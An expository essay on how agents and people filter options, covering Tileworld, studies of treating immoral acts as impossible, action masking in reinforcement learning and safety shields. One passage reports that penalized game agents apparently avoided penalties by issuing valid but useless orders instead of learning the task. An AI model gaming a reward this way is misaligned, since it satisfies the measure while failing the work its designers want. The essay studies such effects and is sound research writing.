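The original Tileworld gave the agent very little to deliberate about, so it was hard to see how much filtering could reduce deliberation. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, by Pollack and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that added fuel to manage, extra points for tiles that matched the shape of the hole, and stockpiles to build. They ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change.

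More committed agents tended to score higher. Pollack compared the most and least committed agents and found that the advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, peaked and then shrank. It was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In a slow world there are few options to filter out, and the agent usually has time to consider them all anyway. In a faster one, deliberation uses up time the agent needs for acting. But when the world changes very quickly, an agent completes so few tasks that missing a good one matters more.

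Even at the fastest rate of change in Pollack's experiment, the most committed agent did not fall behind the least committed one, whereas in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment the cautious agents eventually did better. The different rules for reconsidering may explain this, since Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents could not react to anything until they had finished a plan. Pollack's fastest worlds also provide little evidence, because both agents did very badly in them.

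Cariani objects that comparing scores works as an override only because of how Tileworld awards points. Suppose an agent has 90 points and its goal is to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading to a distant hole worth 50 points when a hole worth 10 appears next to the agent. Filling the nearby hole would meet the goal at once, but the override doesn't let this option through because its score is lower. Cariani suggests letting an option through if it is good enough in any one respect that the agent can check with very little computation, such as distance. This would let the nearby hole through, but would still exclude an option whose advantages are all hard to assess.

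### Possibilities that people leave out

People also seem to leave out options without weighing them. In one of three studies in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017), participants read about somebody with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible, either quickly or after reflection. When hurried, they called immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40% of the time, according to TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*. They rarely did so after reflection. Time pressure made no real difference to their judgments of ordinary solutions, such as taking a taxi.

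A later study from Phillips's laboratory, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, repeated the test with 192 people, 12 stories and 240 actions. In one story, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class when she realizes it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream, lie that the cake is nut-free, postpone the party for a month or zap the nuts out of the cake. Participants who had to answer within 1.55 seconds were again more likely than the others to call immoral and irrational actions impossible.

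Hurried participants were also more willing to call physically impossible actions possible, so time pressure did not simply make people answer "no" more often. Random guessing could explain both changes, but it should also have made answers to different questions less consistent. Instead, when another 584 people answered five moral questions about the same actions, such as whether each was acceptable and whether Emily should do it, their answers about the immoral actions were more consistent under time pressure. The average correlation between answers to different questions about these actions was 0.23 when people took their time and 0.83 when they answered quickly.

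Hurried participants were also more likely to make the reverse mistake, judging that merely improbable actions were not permissible. One of these actions was finding a nut-free cake somewhere in the house, which would harm nobody.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the main effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before they collected the data. The effect depended on how immoral the act was, for example killing a person or torturing a child. They also set some stories in wartime, when killing enemy combatants is permissible, but this did not change people's answers in the way they had expected. Perhaps quick judgments of possibility adjust poorly when the rules change, though one unexpected result is weak evidence for that.

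All these experiments showed participants the immoral option and asked about it. They therefore measure how people classify an option they are given, and cannot show whether someone in Emily's situation would think of lying unprompted. Some participants may also have taken "possible" to mean "acceptable", as people do when they say "you can't do that" about something rude.

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, review research on which options people think of, and conclude that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. On this account, an action that is nearly always bad may be slow to come to mind even when it is the right one. For example, someone who sees a child locked in a hot car may be slow to think of breaking the window.

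Cushman defends the habit as practical. He told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people shouldn't do immoral or irrational things, so they call them impossible and concentrate on options worth their time. But someone who thought that nobody could do wrong would be easy to cheat. In Neuroscience News' *The Impossibility of Immorality*, Phillips suggests that people use a second way of thinking to foresee others' bad behaviour, and keep the restricted one for themselves and those close to them. This doesn't fit the experiments very well, since the characters in the stories were strangers to the participants.

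### The unthinkable

Some philosophers regard such blind spots as part of a good character. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save either his wife or another person in equal danger, but not both. A moral theorist might defend his saving her by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replies that a husband who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would act simply on the thought that she is his wife.

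That example is about an unnecessary reason, and the man has no forbidden option to ignore. But in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams also describes people who find certain acts unthinkable and would consider it dishonourable even to count them among the alternatives.

In *Rationality and the Unthinkable* (1988), Harry Frankfurt uses "unthinkable" differently from Williams. He calls an act unthinkable for someone who cannot bring himself to do it, even if he has considered it and believes he has good reason to. Frankfurt's example is Lord Fawn, from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Fawn hears that his fiancée has been seen with another man and has the chance to question a witness, but finds that he cannot go through with it. Frankfurt thinks that limits like this help to make people who they are. Fawn's limit works like a test because it stops an act he has already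 considered, whereas the people Williams describes never consider the act.

A person who cannot consider an option may not notice when it is the right one. Suppose a patient talks about killing a neighbour, and his therapist cannot consider breaking a patient's confidence. The therapist may never ask how serious the patient is or whether he owns a weapon, because the answers matter mainly to someone who might warn the neighbour. The therapist then lacks the facts that would show a warning was needed. Fawn's limit comes later, but it also keeps him from learning what the witness saw.

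Refusing to consider an act does have advantages, because a person who weighs up whether to torture someone each time the question arises can be talked into it by a clever or false argument. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) tries to keep this protection without excluding useful options. Hare recommends that people normally follow firm principles without questioning them, and think critically only when choosing principles or when principles conflict. Like a filter with an override, this approach needs something to trigger the critical thinking. A professional code can provide a trigger by requiring therapists to consider giving a warning whenever a patient threatens somebody, but only for exceptions its drafters foresaw.

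## Action masks in reinforcement learning

Neural networks trained with an action mask may never learn what makes an action valid, because nothing in their training teaches it. Masks still make training much faster in many tasks. Both effects come from the way a mask changes the updates to the network.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A neural network usually represents the policy by producing one number per action, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits *l* into probabilities:

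probability of action *i* = exp(*l*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*l*ⱼ) over all actions *j*)

A higher logit means a higher probability. A policy gradient method lets the program act, records the reward that follows, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each logit.

### One masked action

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a small example in which a program chooses once among four actions, each of which earns a reward of 1. All four logits start at 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If the program chooses the first action, the gradient for its logit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the gradient for each of the other logits is −0.25.

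Now suppose the third action is invalid. The mask replaces that action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before the softmax. The table shows what changes if the program again chooses the first action.

| | First action | Second action | Third action (invalid) | Fourth action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
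| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The third gradient is zero because the mask replaces the network's logit with a constant, so changing that logit does not change any probability.

The policy gradient theorem still applies when a mask from outside the network changes the action probabilities. The theorem shows that policy gradient updates point, on average, towards higher expected reward. It requires the probabilities to be differentiable, meaning that they change smoothly with the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and the mask together are therefore an ordinary policy, and the masked gradient is the true gradient of that policy.

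It is easy to implement masking incorrectly by choosing actions with the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. When all three valid actions earn the same reward, the correct gradient, averaged over those three choices, is zero for every action. The naive version lowers the invalid action's logit by 0.25 on average and raises each of the others by about 0.08, so it trains the network to avoid the invalid action, which correct masking does not do.

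### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón also compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent had to send a worker to harvest resources and bring them back to its base, earning 1 point for each harvest and 1 for each return. A game lasted at most 200 steps. At every step, the agent chose a unit to command by naming its square, and usually only two squares were valid. With two valid squares, a random guess is right one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map and one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map.

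The researchers trained each agent for 500,000 steps and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still give a valid unit an impossible order.

| Map | Trained and run with the mask | Best result with a penalty | Trained with the mask, run without it |
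|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the largest map, masked agents earned their first point after about 350 steps, while agents with penalties took between 7,000 and 9,600. The slow start does not fully explain why the agents with penalties failed, because they still had most of their training left. With a penalty of 0, they named an invalid square in about 198 of the 200 steps. With a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1, they stopped naming invalid squares but still earned only 0.5 or 0.25 points. They had not learned to harvest, and presumably avoided the penalty by giving valid units orders that achieved nothing.

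Naive masking did surprisingly well, scoring 59.6 on the smallest map because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest a second supply. But the policy changed much more abruptly between updates than with correct masking. On the largest map, naive masking needed 49% of the training steps to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) reports a similar result in factory scheduling. In the study, a program learned to assign jobs to machines that sometimes break down. On a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the masked program improved steadily over five million steps. Without the mask, the simulator replaced each invalid action with a random valid one, and training fluctuated more and ended with a lower reward. The researchers decided against penalizing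 invalid actions, partly because a penalty shifts the learning from scheduling to working out which actions are valid.

They also used the mask to simulate breakdowns. When a machine fails, the mask gives it zero probability and the program picks the next-best option. An operator can switch off an action this way without retraining the network, which is hard to do with a penalty.

### Suppressing actions the agent will need

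An agent trained without a mask wastes turns on invalid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a less obvious problem. Training lowers the probability of an action in states where it is invalid. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, this also lowers the action's probability in states the agent has not reached yet, including those where the action is valid and necessary.

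In the paper's example, an agent must walk right along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. At first, every action is equally likely. In the corridor, moving right brings the agent closer to the goal and descending does nothing, so each update makes "right" more likely and "descend" less likely. The network treats the staircase much like the rest of the corridor, so these updates also make "descend" less likely there. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, it is very unlikely to choose "descend", although this is the only place where the action works.

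The size of the effect depends on how similar the states look. Suppose the network represents each state as a list of numbers, called features, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. The corridor has features (1, 0) and the staircase has (0.8, 0.6). If training in the corridor lowers the logit of "descend" there by 5, it also lowers the one at the staircase by 0.8 × 5 = 4. With 43 actions, the probability of descending at the staircase falls from an initial 1 in 43 to at most e⁻⁴/43, or about 1 in 2,300.

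Zabounidis and colleagues prove the general version for policies of this form. Let *n* be the number of actions and *s*\* a state that the agent has not yet visited, in which action *a* is valid. If all actions start out equally likely, then

probability of *a* in *s*\* ≤ e^(−*K*)/*n*,

where *K* is the total amount by which training has lowered the logit of *a* in *s*\*. Two conditions must hold until the agent first reaches *s*\*. One is that in every visited state, *a* is invalid and worth less than the best valid action. The other is that the features of *s*\* overlap with the average features of the visited states, where states that push *a* down harder count for more.

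The paper describes the suppression as exponential, and the bound does shrink exponentially as *K* grows, but *K* need not grow steadily with training. Each update adds to *K* in proportion to the probability that *a* still has in the visited states, so updates have less effect as that probability falls. In the simplest case, where all states look alike and the other logits barely move, the second halving of the probability takes about twice as long as the first.

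The suppression was still severe in practice. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, an agent can descend only from a ladder and only after killing eight monsters on that floor. Without masks, the probability of descending when it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, so the agents could not reach the lower floors. With masks, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a MiniHack task with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door without masks fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

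A common remedy for neglected actions is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across actions. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a formula for the minimum probability that such a bonus should guarantee. But with the settings used for two of their three networks and a largest reward of 1, the formula gives e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. A bigger bonus raises the minimum but makes the agent behave more randomly everywhere.

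Suppression mostly delayed learning. After a billion frames, the largest network scored 43.9 in Craftax without masks and 45.6 with them. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game, it scored 19.2 without masks and 18.9 with them. Huang and Ontañón found much larger gaps, but in a different game and with training runs 2,000 times shorter, so those gaps may partly reflect how early the training stopped.

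### Running without the mask

Masking prevents suppression by cutting off the updates for invalid actions. Those updates would also have trained the network to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, with masked training, the correlation between the network's internal features in the two kinds of state stayed between about 0.8 and 1. The network's features for a ladder were therefore almost the same as those for bare floor.

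Agents trained with a mask can perform much worse when it is removed. Huang and Ontañón's agents lost more than half their score on the largest map, where they chose invalid squares in about 150 of 200 steps. A simplified case shows why map size matters. Suppose each square has its own logit, starting at 0, and only two squares hold units. Masked updates change only those two logits, and they can raise one only by lowering the other, because the entries of each gradient add up to zero. If training moves them to 5 and −5, the masked policy picks the first unit more than 99.99% of the time. Without the mask, every other square also gets some probability, so the first unit's probability falls to about 91% on the smallest map and 21% on the largest.

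In Craftax, the largest network's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, the score an agent would get by losing nine health points and achieving nothing. In the MiniHack task, a masked agent that scored a perfect 1.0 fell to 0.3, and its ordinary test results would not have warned a designer of this. Bi and colleagues' route planners came to depend on their computed look-ahead in much the same way. The harvesting agents may have kept some ability because they controlled the same few units throughout the game, whereas the valid actions in Craftax keep changing.

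A designer might have the mask only during training. For instance, a simulator can provide an exact list of valid actions, but a physical robot has no such list. For these cases, Zabounidis and colleagues also train the network to predict validity. They add one output per action to estimate whether the action is valid in the current state, and compare it with the true mask during training. Afterwards, the agent masks every action whose estimated chance of being valid is 50% or less.

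The predictor is right about 99% of the time, but with 43 actions and independent errors, at least one prediction would be wrong in about 35% of states. Actions that are rarely valid are a bigger problem. If taking a staircase were valid in only 1% of states, a predictor that always called it invalid would also be right 99% of the time, but the agent could never take one. The researchers therefore give more weight to errors that would change what the agent does. The table gives Craftax scores for the largest network, and its last two rows compare this weighting with a standard method that focuses on hard cases but treats all actions alike.

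| Training | Score with true masks | Score without true masks |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predictor, all actions weighted alike | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and predictor, errors weighted by their effect | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The agent with the predictor scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 without them, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% drop because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent that never had masks. Without true masks, then, the agent with the predictor did no better than one trained without any. In a further experiment, an unmasked agent with a predictor caught up with the masked ones by 400 million frames, and masked training did not produce a better predictor. If the true mask will be missing later, using it in training seems to speed up early learning and do little else. Learning to predict validity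 did help the agent that kept its true masks, raising its score from 45.6 to 48.8.

A predicted mask also offers a weaker guarantee than a true one. It can allow an invalid action, and it can exclude a valid one as completely as Amarel's counts exclude the bridge. However, people can inspect it, compare it with the true mask and correct particular mistakes before the agent is deployed.

Lassoued and colleagues propose another way to make the policy itself learn the mask, by adding a term to the training objective equal to a constant times the total probability that the network gives to invalid actions. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this term acts on every invalid action in a visited state, including those the agent never tries. They use it only for the permanent rules of scheduling, since a policy gains nothing from learning that a machine happened to break down. They do not test whether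 the trained agent can manage without the mask. As in the staircase argument, lowering an action's probability wherever it is invalid could also suppress it in states where it is valid.

### MuZero

The game-playing program AlphaZero used the rules of the game to mask illegal moves at every position in its search tree. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plans with a model learned from experience and has no access to the rules inside the tree. It masks illegal moves only at the root, which is the real position on the board. Deeper in the tree it relies on its network, which soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

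Agents with correct masks also never take invalid actions in training, but their networks don't learn to avoid them. MuZero's network does, because MuZero trains it to match the share of the search that each action received and compares these shares with the network's unmasked probabilities. In the four-action example, a search divided equally among the valid actions gives targets of 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, while the network's probabilities are 0.25 each. The update lowers the invalid action's logit by 0.25 and raises the others by about 0.08, the same changes that naive masking makes on average.

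This should expose MuZero to suppression as well. The risk is probably small in Go, because almost every point is a legal move in many positions, which gives the network many chances to learn when each move is available. A game with a rare but essential move, such as descending a staircase, would be a harder test.

MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, its learned policy gives illegal moves low probability but does not exclude them. The search also continues past the end of the game, so it can include impossible positions, such as a Go board with a new stone on an occupied point. MuZero still plays at a superhuman level, because the search mostly follows moves that the policy rates as probable, and the learned model tends to be more accurate for those. The root mask guarantees that MuZero never plays an illegal move, although an impossible continuation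 could still distort its estimate of a legal one.

The approach depends on the search using the policy to choose which branches to explore. As *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, some planning methods do not explore the most promising branches first, and others evaluate every successor of a position. These methods would spend time on illegal branches even if the policy gave them a very low probability. The agent in that study instead learns to predict the legal actions directly, so any planner can skip the others.

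### Learning an unknown mask

In the examples so far, the true mask was available during training. In some problems nobody can supply it, or computing it takes too long, as with exact masks for large delivery rounds. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building. Each action refines the design, and finding out whether the result meets the project's requirements may take an extensive simulation. Checking every possible design in advance would take too much computation, so the program has to learn the mask while it learns what to do.

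In this model, the learner plays a series of episodes of *H* steps each. An invalid action sends the learner to a "cemetery state", where it stays without reward for the rest of the episode. Every attempted action also reveals an exact score, positive for valid actions and negative for invalid ones. The score is a weighted sum of *d* known features, with unknown weights.

This makes each attempt informative. Suppose there are two features, and the learner tries an action with features (1, 0), which scores 0.6, and one with features (0, 1), which scores −0.8. The learner now knows both weights and can classify every other action without trying it. An action with features (2, 1) scores 0.4 and is valid, while one with features (1, 1) scores −0.2 and is invalid. With *d* features, *d* suitable attempts are enough to determine the whole mask.

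Reboul and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward that the learner misses compared with the best policy under the true mask. They first analyze an optimistic learner, which considers every set of weights that fits its observations and acts as if the most favourable one were true. Either its plan is as good as the best policy, or it reaches an undecided action and learns something new about the weights. Over *T* episodes, its regret is therefore at most

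*H* × min(*T*, *d*).

They also construct a problem on which every learner's expected regret is, in the worst case, at least

(*H*/4) × min(*T*, *d* − 1).

In that problem, the learner faces a row of doors, only one of which is valid. With 20 doors and 10 steps per episode, *d* is 21, so over a long series of episodes the bounds are 50 and 210. A learner that tries the doors in random order opens 9.5 wrong ones on average and loses 10 points each time, so its average regret is 95.

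Although the two bounds are close, a second example shows that the optimistic learner is not good enough. Some of the wrong doors now lead to a corridor worth 8 or 9 points in total, while the right door is worth 10. At the corridor's last step, the learner can test any of the remaining doors and lose at most 2 points instead of 10. But the optimistic learner never uses the corridor, because any untried door might be worth 10.

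Reboul and colleagues' second method, λ-planning, does use it. The method sets an artificial reward, λ, for reaching an undecided action, and the learner takes only actions it knows to be valid on the way there. The method chooses the smallest λ at which exploring looks as good as the best policy that could still prove possible. This λ limits how much reward the learner gives up for information, and the regret is at most the sum of the λ values for each new direction it learns among the features.

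On 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, λ-planning did only slightly better than the optimistic learner as the number of features grew. Its advantage was larger when both methods started with knowledge of a similar mask from an earlier task, because λ-planning could then use more actions already known to be valid.

The model also shows why penalties are an inefficient way to learn a mask. An action's validity is fixed, and one attempt reveals it. A penalty mixes that information with rewards that vary for other reasons, so the learner has to repeat the mistake to separate them. If an action's reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty is 0.1, the penalty is twice the standard error after about 400 attempts. Keeping validity separate from reward also lets a designer add mask learning to an existing method for learning rewards. Under certain assumptions, the extra regret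 is *H* times the number of invalid attempts the learner may need, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

Exact scores are a strong assumption, since many real checks give only a pass or fail. The method also learns a rule by breaking it, perhaps as many as *d* times. A collapse in a simulated building only wastes some computing time. But where a single violation would do real harm, the designer needs a mask before the learner takes its first action, for example one derived from a model and a safety proof.

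## Shields against unsafe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how to compute such a mask from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. They called the resulting component a shield, a term from earlier work on supervising ordinary control programs while they run.

### From a rule to a game

The rule is a formula in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The formula requires the water level to always stay above 0 and below 100 litres. It also requires the inlet valve to stay open or closed for three seconds after each change, which limits wear.

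A shield can enforce only a safety rule, meaning a rule whose violations always show up within a finite time. For example, it can enforce "the tank never overflows" but not "somebody eventually refills the tank", because however long the tank has stood empty, somebody could still refill it later.

The model, which researchers call an abstraction, covers only what matters to the rule. In the tank's model, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model omits how much energy the heater uses at each level, which the agent has to learn. It must allow every event that can happen, and it may also allow some that never do.

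The rule and the model define a game between the agent and the environment. The environment may do anything the model allows, and the agent wins if the rule is never broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve could let in 6 litres before it is allowed to close again, with nothing flowing out, so opening it at 94 could bring the tank to 100, and an alarm set to go off at 99 would be too late to prevent this.

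### A corridor with a cliff

A smaller game can be solved by hand. A corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right, with a cliff beyond cell 5. On each turn a robot can wait or move one cell left or right. From cell 3 it can also step out of the corridor into a doorway, and later step back. A cart also waits or moves one cell right, towards the cliff, on each turn, and it stops for good in cell 5. The robot and the cart move at the same time, and they crash if they end up in the same cell or try to pass through each other. The robot must never crash or fall off the cliff.

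There are 25 states in which neither has happened yet. The robot is in the doorway in five of them and to the left of the cart in ten, and in all 15 it can wait forever. In the other ten, the cart is behind the robot, and these states need further analysis.

The procedure removes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The first round removes only the state with the robot in cell 5 and the cart in cell 4. If the robot waits, the cart may hit it. If it moves left, it crashes whatever the cart does, and if it moves right, it falls.

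The second round removes two states. With the robot in cell 5 and the cart in cell 3, waiting may lead to the state just removed, and moving left may end in a crash in cell 4. With the robot in cell 4 and the cart in cell 3, the robot can avoid an immediate crash only by moving right, but the cart may follow. The third round removes two more states, the fourth removes one, and the fifth removes none, leaving 19 of the 25 states.

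The table shows the result for the ten states with the cart behind the robot.

| Robot's cell | Cart in 1 | Cart in 2 | Cart in 3 | Cart in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Move right | – | – | – |
| 3 | Wait or enter doorway | Enter doorway | – | – |
| 4 | Move left | Lost (round 3) | Lost (round 2) | – |
| 5 | Lost (round 4) | Lost (round 3) | Lost (round 2) | Lost (round 1) |

The shield permits only the actions that lead to a winning state whichever way the cart moves. When the robot is in cell 3 and the cart is in cell 1, a check of only the next turn would allow the robot to move right, because nothing bad could happen on that turn. The shield forbids the move because, if the cart moved to cell 2 on the same turn, the robot would be in cell 4 with no guaranteed way back to the doorway.

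The shield also never lets the robot enter cell 5, because it is designed for the cart's worst-case behavior. If the cart has broken down in cell 1, the robot could enter cell 5 safely, but the shield still blocks the move because the model doesn't rule out the cart rolling again.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

Cano and colleagues define a strategy as a function that gives a set of permitted actions for each history of states. A winning strategy always permits at least one action and never lets the agent break the rule. The most permissive winning strategy permits every action that at least one winning strategy permits. In the corridor, it is the list of permitted actions that the removal procedure produces.

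Such a strategy exists because the agent's ability to stay safe from a given state does not depend on how it reached that state. The actions of two winning strategies can therefore be combined, and the agent will still be safe. This would not work for a rule such as "eventually reach the doorway". An agent that waits one more turn may always be able to arrive later, but if it is allowed to wait on every turn, it might never arrive.

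A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action against the same list and, if it is not there, substitutes one that is. Cano and colleagues point out that both shields therefore come from the same computation. Both interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only when it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

A pre-shield is an action mask that excludes unsafe actions by construction before the agent chooses, while a post-shield checks the agent's choice and repairs it if it is unsafe. Both give the same guarantee about what the robot does, because both rely on a table that has been proved correct for the model. Testing usually carries the risk that a long search will find the test's mistakes, but the proof rules out such mistakes within the model.

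The choice does matter for learning. A post-shield can be attached to a finished policy, which needs no information about the shield. But if the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the agent for the unsafe action or giving it whatever reward the replacement earned. The second method gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield replaces them with safe ones, so its final policy may often choose unsafe actions. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training, because even a penalty does not guarantee that the agent will learn to avoid every unsafe action.

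The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This keeps the action closer to the agent's first choice and lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

### The first shielded learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in four simulated settings. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order on one of two grids. On one grid it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and on the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing each shield took two seconds or less. Only the unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. But on the grid with the opponent, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path.

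In the second setting, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The third setting was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same. In the water tank, all the learners found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

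The test conditions favoured the shields. In the grids, the model matched the environment exactly. In Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure both, so the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of its instruments.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. Before the agent starts, there must be an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state, because without a model there is no way to tell which actions are permitted.

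### Speed, acceleration and jerk

The danger to a car one metre from a wall depends on how fast it is moving. A rule that limits only the car's position can keep it from hitting the wall, but may let it approach fast and then brake hard enough to injure someone. Cano and colleagues therefore extend shields to enforce limits on speed, acceleration, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

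They calculate all of these from successive positions. If a car is at 10, 13 and 15 metres at one-second intervals, its speed was 3 metres per second and then 2, so its acceleration was −1 metre per second squared. An acceleration limit therefore involves three positions, but the third is the one the car is about to move to, so the shield has to store only the present position and the one before.

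In general, a limit on the *k*-th derivative requires a memory of exactly *k* positions, including the present one. The proof that fewer positions are not enough uses a game in which the environment reveals one of two signals, the agent passes through a row of identical cells, and the agent must then repeat the signal. If the agent's memory is one position too short, it contains only identical cells by the end, so the agent cannot tell which signal it saw.

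Keeping this history takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the work grows with the number of positions raised to the power *k* + 1. With 100 positions, that means a million sequences of three positions for an acceleration limit and 100 million sequences of four for a jerk limit. Cano and colleagues reduce the work by checking the limits in order, so they don't compute the acceleration for a history that already breaks the speed limit.

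On one grid of about 57,000 positions, with limits up to the fourth derivative, the standard method did not finish within a minute. The direct method took 48 seconds, and the version that goes through the limits in order took 19 seconds. On a somewhat larger grid, with a faster vehicle and looser limits, none of the three finished in time. Going through the limits in order saves more time when the early limits rule out more, and it was sometimes slightly slower when they ruled out little.

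### Masking, replacing and projecting

When actions are numbers rather than items on a short list, there are several ways to enforce the same safe set. Suppose a robot can steer anywhere from −10 to 10, only −2 to 4 is safe, and the agent proposes 7. Projection would change this to 4, the nearest safe value, while replacement might pick a random value between −2 and 4.

Masking would have to stop the agent from proposing 7. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this by scaling the full range of actions down to the safe range. Its formula works only if the two ranges have the same centre, so the example would have to use −2 to 2 as the safe range, and 7 would become 1.4. The agent could then no longer choose the safe values between 2 and 4.

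The study compared the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a small drone hovering while random disturbances pushed it. It used five learning algorithms and trained each version ten times, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. The shielded agents never broke the safety rules, but the unshielded agents still broke them after their learning had levelled off.

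On the drone, which showed the differences more clearly, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward of the three and intervened considerably less often than projection. One reason may be that projection always moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set. This often left the drone with few safe actions on the next step, and small rounding errors could leave the program with no solution.

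Adding a fixed penalty for each intervention gave both replacement and projection their highest rewards and fewest interventions, and both did better than the average unshielded agent. In the grid with the moving opponent, however, penalties had led Alshiekh's robot to a worse path, so they may not help in every task.

The result is weak evidence against masking in general, because the squeezing formula was new and throws away safe actions whenever the safe range is off-centre. The formula did well on the pendulum and gave mixed results on the drone. The researchers found masking easy to use and effective when actions come as a short list. They also mention an earlier study of cruise control in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

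All three methods need a safe set, and computing one is often the harder problem. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one widely used exact method becomes infeasible for systems described by more than four numbers, and even the simplified drone has six. Designers therefore use methods that find only some of the safe actions but never accept an unsafe one, provided the model is right.

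### Robots that follow instructions

The newest robot controllers are vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody has computed a winning region for a robot tidying an ordinary home, so a more practical approach is to shortlist a few actions to which the policy assigns high probability and choose among them with a safety check.

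Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that such a check can keep an action that leads to a dead end, from which the policy can never finish the task safely. In their example, the policy gives four actions probabilities of 16/27, 8/27, 2/27 and 1/27. The first causes immediate harm. The second is harmless in itself but leads to a dead end. The third leads to safe completion a quarter of the time, and the fourth always does.

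The policy's most likely action is the harmful one. A filter that removes it leaves the dead end as the most likely, with 8/11 of the remaining probability. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of safe completion gives zero for the harmful action and the dead end, 0.5/27 for the third action and 1/27 for the fourth, so the policy's least likely action is the best choice.

"Dead end" here means that this particular policy cannot finish, although a better one might. This failure differs from leaving a shield's winning region, since a robot that waits forever in the corridor's doorway satisfies its shield but never completes its task.

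Choosing from a short list can also miss the best action, either because it isn't among the candidates or because a rule wrongly rejects it. To save time, a system may compare candidates only when the policy's own choice looks suspicious. If that choice leads to a dead end but looks normal, the system carries it out without considering alternatives.

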